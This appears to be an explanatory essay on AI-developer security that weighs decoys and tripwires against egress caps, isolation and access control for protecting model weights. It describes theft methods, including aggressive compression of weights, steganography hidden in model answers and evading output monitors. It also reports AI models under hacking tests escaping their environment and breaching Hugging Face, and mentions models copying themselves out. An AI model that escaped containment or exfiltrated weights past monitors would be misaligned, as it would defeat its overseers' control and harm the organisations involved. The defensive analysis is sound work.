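# Whether AI developers should spend part of their security budgets on deception

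## What is being protected, from whom, and what counts as deception

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, hold files that criminals, rivals and foreign intelligence services would like to have. The usual defence is prevention, which means stopping intruders from getting in or data from getting out. In deception, the defender plants fake machines, passwords or documents and waits for someone to touch one. These decoys do not stop an intruder, but they can reveal one whom the other measures missed. Both kinds of defence draw on the same budget and security team, so a developer has to choose how much, if anything, to spend on decoys. The choice is hardest for developers that expect attacks from the most capable states, because those attackers may anticipate decoys and avoid them.

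### Model weights, and why a theft is final

Thieves' main target is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. In a report on securing weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) described them as the product of everything a developer spends on building a model, including computing power, training data and its own improvements to the algorithms. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

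A thief steals weights by copying them, so the developer's own files stay in place and there may be no sign of the theft. The thief can then run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot suspend an account, change the model or delete the file. The thief can also pass on further copies. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author pointed out that a developer normally monitors how customers use a model through its API, the interface that passes queries to the developer's servers, but cannot do this once somebody runs the model independently. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Nevo acknowledged that newer models will overtake a stolen one, so a state in an economic race might gain only a few years' advantage, but somebody who wants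 to do harm with a dangerous model loses nothing when a better one appears elsewhere.

Developers also keep secret the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them. Weights are easier to guard because a developer can keep them in a few places. A frontier model's weights also run to terabytes, so the developer can measure and limit how much data leaves its systems, which wouldn't contain an idea.

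### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching Security Level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system that can withstand attacks of that class.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Matching Security Level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
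| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most of these efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders bring less money and skill but start with access | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
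| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at OC5 than at OC4, and the claim that defenses will stop the attack weakens from "likely" to "plausibly". Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special forces. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Most of the argument about decoys concerns the OC5 attacker, called here the top-tier state attacker.

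The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers, uses the same measure. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an adversary equivalent to about 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and its draft concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. The draft also treats an AI model that might try to copy itself out as an insider, but it does not yet contain measures specific to that threat.

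These budget figures can overstate what another attack would cost a well-equipped state. RAND warned that a state with standing teams and a stock of unpublished software flaws pays far less for one more operation than it paid to build those capabilities. An estimate that a break-in "costs $500,000" is therefore a poor guide to what would deter such an attacker.

Experts disagree about how well any defence works against the most capable attackers. Nevo said that security staff see tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well, but that there is "huge uncertainty" at the upper levels. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo rejected the idea that standard industry practice is enough, because known breaches contradict it. He also thought the fatalists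 overstated their case, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

### How a theft proceeds, and where each defence acts

A break-in over a network has roughly five stages: entry, gaining privileges, moving towards the weights, copying them, and exfiltration (moving the stolen data out of the victim's network). Nevo sketched a simple case in which an attacker sends an employee a message or lures them to a website, and code then runs on the employee's computer. From there the attacker moves to the company's servers, reaches the weights, copies them and sends them out.

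Hardening mainly helps to keep intruders out. It means removing or closing the weaknesses they could use, by patching software, isolating systems and cutting programs that nobody needs. At SL3, for instance, RAND expects staff devices to install critical security updates within two days. Patching cannot close a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and some ways in need no software flaw. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of any computer an employee plugs it into. Decoys are of limited use at this stage because a fake server that faces the internet receives a stream of untargeted probing, most of it unrelated to a planned theft.

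Once inside, the intruder usually has an ordinary employee's rights, which should not be enough to reach the weights, so they next look for passwords, keys or an administrator's account. Access control applies at this stage. It consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine which people, machines and programs may reach an asset, such as hardware security keys for logging in and a rule that two people must approve any change to sensitive code. A decoy can also work at this stage, because an intruder who searches a computer for passwords cannot easily tell a planted one from a real one.

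The intruder then moves from machine to machine towards the weights, which security staff call lateral movement. Hardening and access control both slow this down, for example by keeping weights on machines that do nothing else. Decoys are best suited to this stage, because an outsider does not know the layout of the network and risks touching a decoy whenever they explore it. An employee who already knows the layout has less need to explore.

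At the copying stage, the intruder may find the weights encrypted, or behind an interface that answers queries but never releases the weights themselves. RAND's SL3 requires such interfaces even for authorised researchers and lets no more than 20 people copy the weights. A decoy here would be a fake weight file, placed beside the real one or where the intruder would reach it first.

An egress limit, which is a cap or rule on data leaving the network, constrains exfiltration. In one of RAND's examples, a server's output interface releases 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief could manage with a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed copy of a model still performs decently, but even a tenth would take about 28 years. Decoys are of little use by this stage. A fake password among the stolen files may still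 raise an alert when the thief tries it, but by then the real weights may also have been stolen.

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, shows how patient such attackers can be. According to Nevo, they put a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, then chose more than 200 of these for further attack. Their program stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting them, and they directed its spread through each victim's network by hand. The dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery, was estimated at about 14 months.

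Some thefts skip most of this path. A researcher with full read access can begin at the copying stage. An attacker might also try to reconstruct a model from its answers to a great many queries, which RAND lists as model extraction. That attacker would not need to enter the network, so a decoy there would give no warning.

### What counts as a decoy

A decoy is any fake asset that a defender places to raise an alert when an intruder interacts with it. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service, such as a server inside an AI developer's network that is named as a weight store but does no real work. A honeytoken, or canary token, is a decoy credential, file or record that raises an alert when somebody uses or opens it. For example, a developer might leave a fake cloud access key in a researcher's settings file. The key unlocks nothing, but any attempt to use it alerts the security team. As an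 illustration, RAND proposes putting a fake copy of the weights (a honeytoken) on a badly secured server to which no employee has access (a honeypot).

The other terms describe how much the defender intends to do with the fake. A tripwire is a simple decoy meant only to raise an alert, not to hold the intruder or study their methods. An example is a folder named after an unreleased model that alerts the security team when anyone opens it. The fake access key is both a tripwire and a honeytoken. A deception programme is a staffed, continuing effort to plan, place, refresh and monitor many decoys. At an AI developer, this might be a small team that maintains fake accounts, servers and training runs across the research network, updates them whenever the real systems change, and responds to their alerts at any hour.

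Ordinary monitoring covers real assets. At SL3, RAND calls for automated detection of unusual activity around the weights, such as a jump in the volume of data, a change in traffic patterns or a very long connection. A researcher who starts a new kind of experiment can produce all of these, so someone has to check whether the activity is theft or ordinary work. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so any contact with one needs an explanation. False alarms still occur, for example when a curious employee opens the wrong folder or an automatic scanner checks every machine on the network.

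A few measures in RAND's levels resemble deception but are not deceptive. SL4 includes software that sits beside the weights and repeatedly tries to send itself to the internet, but this tests the developer's own isolation and deceives no one. SL4 also includes monitoring systems hidden from most employees, but these watch real assets. The "canary traps" that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list at their fourth level do belong with decoys, because they are deliberate misinformation. Typically a defender gives each person or group a slightly different false detail, so that a leak can be traced to its source.

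RAND lists "effective honeypots" as an SL3 measure and calls for high-quality, heavily monitored ones at SL4. Each level includes everything below it, so decoys are also part of SL5. But in the SL3 entry for honeypots, RAND notes that their use is controversial and that many experts believe they are ineffective, a blunter warning than it gives for any other measure on the SL3 list.

### Decoys in the common security frameworks

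Security teams plan their work with shared catalogues, including three from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK lists attackers' tactics and techniques, which a defender can use to predict an intruder's steps and place decoys in the way. D3FEND lists countermeasures, with decoys under the heading "Deceive". Engage is a framework for planning deception and other deliberate interactions with intruders, and decoys are among its basic tools.

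Thiergart and colleagues build the SL5 standard on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's control SC-26, "Decoys", calls for system components designed to be attacked, so that the organisation can detect, deflect and analyse attacks. These three tasks require quite different amounts of work. A tripwire only detects, whereas analysis needs a more elaborate decoy and people with time to study what the intruder does in it.

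### The public record of attempts on weights

When Nevo spoke in August 2024, he could name two cases in which the weights of a capable model had escaped, and neither was a break-in. In 2023 somebody published the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had been giving to almost anyone who asked and planned to release openly. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral anonymously uploaded a Mistral model known as Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In both cases people outside the developer's control already had the weights, so decoys inside the developer's network would have made no difference.

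Almost no attempts by states to steal model weights are publicly documented. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Thiergart and colleagues, writing in March 2026, therefore base their account of the threat on incentives, arguing that a model that can automate AI research would be very valuable to a rival state. The nearest documented parallels are thefts of other secrets from well-defended companies, such as Operation Aurora, which RAND cites as a phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American firms. The list of known attempts would be short whether states had left weights alone or had taken them unnoticed, so nobody can use it to estimate the yearly chance of a theft, the figure that would be most useful for setting a security budget.

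Developers can take one of three views on how much of their security budget to spend on deception. Some would put prevention first, and get isolation, access control and egress limits working before spending much on decoys. Others would place a few tripwires now, because they are cheap and even good prevention sometimes fails. A third group would fund a full deception programme, with a standing team to spread decoys through the network and keep them convincing, so that an intruder has to doubt everything they find.

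## The case for spending on isolation, access control and egress limits first

Developers who put prevention first point out that nobody can recall stolen weights. An alert after the theft may help investigators, but the thief still has the model, so these developers would spend their money on keeping the weights from leaving. A physical limit on outgoing data does this even if the attackers know about it and nobody notices them. A decoy helps only if an intruder touches it and somebody acts on the alert in time, and an attacker who expects decoys can copy the habits of real employees and leave tempting files alone. On this view, developers should finish paying for the limits before they spend on decoys.

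The argument can hold even if decoys catch some intruders. But it depends on whether the limits work against the best attackers, and whether the developer can install them before those attackers arrive.

AI developers can make better use of egress limits than most companies can, because a model's weights are so large that even a fairly loose cap on outbound data can hold them back. A bank's passwords take up very little data, so a cap tight enough to stop someone from stealing them would also stop the bank's ordinary business.

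### The draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) turns this approach into a list of requirements. It places the weights inside two nested zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff develop and train the most sensitive models there and run them for the company's own use. The network can span several buildings, including city offices, joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

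This network contains the weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that have to read them. Each enclave stays within a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The AI chips will not run unsigned code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Researchers try out new code in the outer zone, where they cannot access the weights.

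With this arrangement, an intruder who takes over a researcher's account in the outer zone can send the model questions but can't launch a copying program inside the enclave. They would have to subvert an approved program or get a malicious one signed, which is harder. They might also combine operations that the chip permits individually but that together leak data, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

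Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them, and at least one must have passed the strictest of the draft's five levels of staff vetting. The developer can enforce this rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. Two authorised people must also be present in the rooms at all times. An attacker who bribes or blackmails one employee therefore still needs another. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise this rule because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

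The hardware cap on outgoing bandwidth, which the draft labels SC-7(10), matters most to the prevention-first argument. A device at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second, regardless of what the software on either side requests. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". They also call for traffic analysis and other monitoring, but the cap is meant to work even if all of that fails. To stay under the cap, a developer can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or send out only a model's conclusions without its intermediate reasoning. The draft doesn't yet give a figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

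Long lead times add to the case for spending on these measures first. Chip makers need years to build in new security features, and a developer can't influence a chip's design once it is final. Secure buildings are also slow to plan and construct. A developer can put off decoys and still set them up quickly when it needs them, but it has to start work on a secure data centre well in advance.

### How long a theft takes under a cap

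*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, states the principle behind egress limits: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, an attacker with a link of 10 gigabits per second can copy them out in about 27 minutes. No security team could count on noticing the transfer, understanding it and cutting the link in that time. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day on outbound data, the same theft would take at least 200 days, and longer if legitimate traffic used part of the allowance.

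However, a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Developers already shrink models to a half or a quarter of their size to run them more cheaply. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can go further, because a developer needs the compressed model to run fast without repairs, while a thief can accept a damaged model and repair it after stealing it.

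Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same to the remaining error, up to four times. After the transfer, the thief rebuilds approximate weights and trains the model a little more. The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). They cut storage from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained the rebuilt model on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random starting weights and the same extra training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so nearly all of the rebuilt model's ability came from the compressed weights.

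Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Their results on a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were less alarming. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, and by 5 percentage points at 3 bits, which is roughly fivefold compression. But they gave this model only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, and a thief would have no reason to stop at that amount.

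The evidence for the paper's higher figures is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, by a factor of 160. They base this on how close the rebuilt weights were to the originals, and did not fully test whether the rebuilt model still worked. By the same measure, larger models seemed easier to compress, which would put frontier developers at greater risk if the same is true of actual performance. The table applies both ratios to the 2 TB example.

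| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 TB) | Compressed 16-fold (125 GB) | Compressed 160-fold (12.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
| 1 GB a day | 5.5 years | 125 days | 12.5 days |

Compression shortens the theft, but an egress limit still slows it. To keep the theft at 200 days, a developer would have to lower the limit from 10 GB a day to 625 MB against 16-fold compression, or to about 63 MB against 160-fold compression. Whether it can do so depends on how much data its users need to receive.

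### Thefts hidden in a model's answers

Many developers sell access to their models, so a large volume of text has to leave their servers every day. An attacker who controls such a server can hide pieces of the weights in that traffic, a practice known as steganography. Brown and colleagues estimated how fast this could go with a simple formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here T is the number of days the theft takes, M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits that an average user receives per day, N is the number of user accounts under the attacker's control, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4 they assumed 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB), compression to one thirty-second, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to a tenth. At the upper end of those ranges, the formula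 gives these times:

| What an average user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
| The text and one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of audio | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |

The kind of output matters even more than compression. Adding one image a day for each user speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, because an image file is much bigger than ten pages of text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send out only its core output, and having separate machines turn this into pictures or speech. Those machines can have fast connections to the public because they don't hold the valuable weights.

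A slower theft also gives the developer more chances to notice it. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assumed, the 16-year theft succeeds about 0.2% of the time and the six-month one about 83% of the time. They chose 0.1% as a plausible level for a careful attacker and did not measure it, so the results illustrate how their model behaves rather than predict how often real thefts would succeed.

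They also tested three changes to the weights themselves. Extra training to make a model harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10%. The second change was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. They found a way for an attacker to undo the rearrangement for one layer, but recovering a whole model this way proved much harder. They preferred the third change, a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. A watermark can help trace stolen weights but can't prevent the theft, so it doesn't replace a cap on egress.

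*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model's answers directly for hidden data. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token and using a random number to pick one. If the developer records the seed that determines the random numbers, a second computer with the same model can work out what the answer should have been. An attacker might hide data by using "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. No reader would notice, but the answer would no longer match the one worked out from the seed.

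Even untampered answers don't match perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Rinberg and colleagues measure how likely each token is, given the seed and this ordinary variation. Usually only one token is plausible. When two are, an attacker can send at most one bit by choosing between them without being detected. Adding up the bits available at each token gives an upper limit on how much anyone can smuggle out undetected, however they encode it.

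On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models Rinberg and colleagues tested, the ceiling came to less than 0.5% of the information in the output. They say this would slow theft by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of about one. The developer needn't check every answer. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Checking also takes less computation than generating, since the second computer can process a finished answer in a single pass.

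The false-alarm rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 10⁻² (1%) in one place and as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in another. For 500-token answers, a 1% rate would mean about five wrongly flagged tokens per answer, while a 0.01% rate would mean about one in every twenty answers. A developer would need to know which rate is correct before deciding how many staff to assign to the alerts.

This kind of checking is a form of detection, but it shares a cap's main advantage, which is that it constrains even attackers who know exactly how it works. They must either exceed the limit and risk discovery or stay below it and wait. The method relies on the strong assumptions that the attacker cannot control the checking computer, alter the logs or predict which answers the developer will check. Rinberg and colleagues also leave out physical theft and side channels, which are indirect leaks such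 as the timing of a computer's responses. They present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, to be used alongside other defences.

Attackers' countermeasures partly offset these measures. Suppose a service with a 2 TB model sends out 500 GB a day. An attacker who could fill the whole stream with stolen data would have the whole model in 4 days. If checking holds the hidden share to 0.5%, the attacker gets 2.5 GB a day and needs 800 days. Compressing the weights 16-fold first cuts that to 50 days, which is still over twelve times as long as with no checking and no compression.

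Defenders can use compression too. In one experiment in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a language model with add-ons for different topics losslessly compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. A developer could compress answers this way before they cross the boundary, expand them on the other side and lower the cap accordingly. This gain is about the same order of magnitude as the one Brown and colleagues showed for the thief on their small model.

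The same paper also makes a much more drastic proposal, in which the strongest model never sends text across the boundary. A weaker model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model sends back ten bits. In tests with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku as the weaker one and Claude Opus as the stronger, Haiku fixed 38% of the programming problems that only Opus could solve, but it fixed 36% when it answered its own questions. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it fixed 7% with Opus's help and 11% without, even though Opus had the correct solutions to consult. For now, a customer behind such a tight cap would lose most of the benefit of paying for the stronger model.

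### What developers have put in place

Some of this research has ties to AI developers. Keri Warr, one of Rinberg's co-authors, works at Anthropic, and their paper includes a report that the company uses egress limits. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also cites a 2025 Anthropic document on egress limits. Rinberg and colleagues thank another researcher for insights from implementing their checking scheme "in real-world settings", but don't name the company.

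These are second-hand signs that developers take the approach seriously. They don't show how tight Anthropic's limits are, whether hardware or software enforces them, or which models they cover. An egress limit could stretch a theft from minutes to hours or to years, so an announcement without a number is weak evidence of protection.

Security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, also contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed as a contributor doesn't imply agreement with everything in the document. Nor does it mean that the contributor's employer has built a weight enclave. The SL5 Task Force says bluntly in its project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that frontier developers' current best practices do not reach SL5.

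### Decoys in the published security levels

In the SL5 draft's sections on protecting systems and communications and on system integrity, Thiergart and colleagues leave out three NIST controls related to deception. These cover decoys (SC-26), concealment and misdirection, which means confusing attackers about the systems in front of them (SC-30), and tainting, which means planting data that reveals whether somebody has removed information (SI-20). The omissions can look like evidence that the people who wrote the security levels thought decoys were a waste of money, which would strengthen the case for leaving them until later.

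The draft's scope explains the omission at least as well, because this first version covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, and fake passwords don't need that much lead time. Thiergart and colleagues also write that SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and they leave mapping these controls to later versions. Decoys could still enter the standard through that mapping. For now, the draft is good evidence that isolation and hardware need early funding, but it doesn't show whether decoys work.

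RAND's levels support the prevention-first view less clearly. They include honeypots at SL3, so a developer that worked through the levels in order would have decoys well before it had SL5 isolation. But the levels describe what a system should contain at each stage, not the order in which to buy the parts, so a developer could follow RAND and still leave decoys until the end of its work on SL3.

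### Where the limits fall short

A cap works only while the weights are much larger than the data that has to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer for whom it fails needs other controls. Text is small enough, but video may not be, and some kinds of training exchange huge amounts of data between sites. The draft requires staff to carry anything above the cap on encrypted drives, which could make training across several sites impractical. The drives also create a second way to take the weights out, one that a bandwidth limit doesn't cover, so the developer has to rely on encryption, guards and the two-person rule. Smaller models would weaken the cap as well. If the weights of a future model with dangerous abilities filled 100 GB instead of 2 TB, the cap would have to be twenty times lower for copying them out to take as long.

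A developer that sells access to its best model can't put an air gap around the servers that run it. It can still limit and check their output, but it loses the strongest layer of isolation for the copies that outsiders can send messages to. The draft avoids this commercial cost by concentrating on internal use. Its main example is a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose best model is valuable for work inside the company. RAND, in contrast, assumed that most uses require a model to be available online around the clock.

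Even an air-gapped network takes in training data, code and hardware from outside. The draft requires developers to keep incoming data separate until they have screened it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that solving this will take research breakthroughs. Somebody could also tamper with equipment before it arrives. The draft requires inspections, and it requires encryption devices to come from two different suppliers, but the supplier rule doesn't cover the device that enforces the bandwidth cap. The claim that the cap holds even against an attacker who knows about it assumes that the attacker has never had access to that device, and top-tier state attackers may have spent decades building up such access.

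Egress caps don't protect secrets small enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief with a year's worth of such ideas can get roughly three times as much out of the same hardware. The experts the researchers consulted rated human routes, such as a careless remark at a conference, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

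Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know the whole of any important technique. This is a form of access control, so the problem of small secrets undermines the case for bandwidth limits but not the case for prevention as a whole. Compartments have no equivalent of the 200-day calculation, however, because nobody can work out the minimum time it takes to leak an idea. Stricter compartments also slow research by preventing scientists from discussing their work with each other. A developer that worries as much about its methods as about its weights therefore has less reason to put nearly all its money into bandwidth limits.

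Timing may be the most awkward problem. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, but thinks that on the default path developers will probably reach it only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. A stolen model would be worth far more by then. Developers can install cruder limits much sooner, and a software cap on outbound data set this month would lengthen a theft from minutes to days or weeks. A top-tier state attacker might well find a way around a software cap, though, which is why the draft calls for hardware.

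A developer that took the prevention-first rule literally would have no decoys until its egress limits were complete, in two or three years. Until then, an intruder who got in would find it easiest to leave with a copy of the model. Supporters of the rule can reply that it covers only money and people that would otherwise go to the limits, and that planting a few fake passwords would not delay a data centre. That reply is reasonable, but it means the rule is mainly an argument against a large deception programme and has little force against a few cheap decoys.

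## The case for a few cheap tripwires now

Haroon Meer founded Thinkst, which sells decoys and gives away simple ones. His main argument for cheap decoys is that companies can use them while they work on security projects that will take a very long time. In the meantime, he told Krebs on Security (2023), they should "just drop these 10 canaries". He has no patience with teams that play "spy versus spy" against intruders, because hardly anyone has the time.

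AI developers are in the position he describes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the company's egress controls preliminary. The company expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected.

Meer sells decoys, but people who don't sell them reach similar conclusions. Ferguson-Walter, a government researcher, argues in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022) that keeping an elaborate honeypot safe, realistic and current takes more effort than many organisations can spare, but that any network can use simple decoys and honeytokens as an early warning. Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software company Chainguard, says tripwires give his company's defensive AI agents more chances to act before an attacker does. Tracebit, which sells decoys, published his endorsement in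 its promotional research, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026).

The argument holds only if alerts from decoys are much more likely to be real than ordinary alerts, and if intruders touch decoys often enough for those alerts to matter.

### How much an alert from a decoy means

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real. The answer depends on how reliably a detector notices intruders, but also on how rare intruders are and how often harmless activity sets the detector off. For a year's alerts, the rule comes down to one fraction:

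chance that an alert is real = real alerts / (real alerts + false alarms)

The numbers below are made up to show how the rule works.

| | Tripwires | Ordinary monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of detecting an intrusion | 50% | 80% |
| Expected real alerts a year | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| False alarms a year | 20 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.5 / 20.5 = 2.4% | 0.8 / 10,000.8 = 0.008% |

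Monitoring misses fewer intruders, but an alert from a tripwire is about 300 times as likely to be real. If each alert takes an hour to investigate, tripwire alerts take about 20 hours a year and monitoring alerts take 10,000, the full working time of five or six people. A team without those people will close most monitoring alerts after a glance and may dismiss a real one.

Even so, about 40 out of 41 tripwire alerts in this example are false, so "high-fidelity", a term decoy vendors often use, overstates their accuracy. Better detection would help only a little. If the tripwires caught every intruder instead of half, the chance that an alert is real would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. Cutting false alarms from 20 a year to two would help more, raising that chance from 2.4% to 20%.

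The comparison also holds when nobody knows how often thieves try. With one intrusion every ten years, only 0.25% of tripwire alerts are real, but that is still about 300 times the share for monitoring alerts.

The example is unfair to good monitoring because it treats all 10,000 alerts alike, whereas a competent team ranks them and looks for several that fit together. That ranking can fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing tests of their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, quotes Hugging Face's own account, which says that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems and that its automated security system did not rate an alert as serious enough to call out the on-call team. Cox, who works for Tracebit, argues that a company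 could safely wake somebody up whenever anyone uses a decoy key from a production system. Such an alert does need less interpretation, but it only occurs if the intruder uses the key.

### From a planted key to an alert

A decoy key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, is one of the most common tripwires. An access key is a pair of text strings that a program uses to log in. *Honeypots for AI Agents* explains that the usual decoy belongs to a real AWS user account, which the defender watches through the service's activity log, CloudTrail. The process has five steps:

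1. The defender creates the account, gives it no useful permissions and issues a key for it.
2. They note where the key will go, such as a settings file on a particular researcher's laptop, and put it there. Each location gets its own key.
3. An intruder finds the key and tries it. A natural first try is a harmless request that asks AWS which account the key belongs to.
4. AWS answers, because the account exists, and records the time of the request and the internet address it came from.
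5. A program that watches the log finds activity on an account that nobody uses, looks up where the key was and alerts the security team, typically within minutes.

AWS records attempts to use the key, so an intruder can't prevent the alert by switching off logging on the laptop. The alert still works if they wait a month and try the key from another country. But if they copy the key and never try it, the defender learns nothing.

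Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes a case in which a tripwire worked. In April 2025 an attacker copied secrets by exploiting a flaw in one of the software company's automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, a tool that finds credentials and checks which ones work. When TruffleHog checked a planted AWS key, Grafana's security team received an alert, and the company says it contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana had planted a separate decoy in each repository (a project's store of code), as well as some for the whole organisation, so the alert also revealed where the attacker had got in.

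One of Thinkst's free decoy keys would have raised no alert in this case, because TruffleHog recognises them without contacting AWS. Grafana had already moved to Thinkst's paid service, partly because its keys are harder to detect. Running TruffleHog takes no special skill, so a developer that relies on free keys may miss ordinary intruders. It could avoid this by paying for better keys or setting up its own decoy accounts.

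The Grafana case is also a satisfied customer's account. Grafana detected an intruder who touched a decoy, but the decoys would not have revealed anyone who avoided them. Grafana Labs itself cautions that advanced attackers use methods that tokens alone won't stop.

### Canaries in saved model files

A thief looking for models may ignore passwords. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy for such a thief, a model file that raises an alert when somebody loads it.

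The method exploits a weakness in pickle, a common format for saving data from Python programs. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. Anyone who can edit the file can add instructions that let them take over the computer that opens it. Files saved by PyTorch, a popular library for training models, can have the same weakness.

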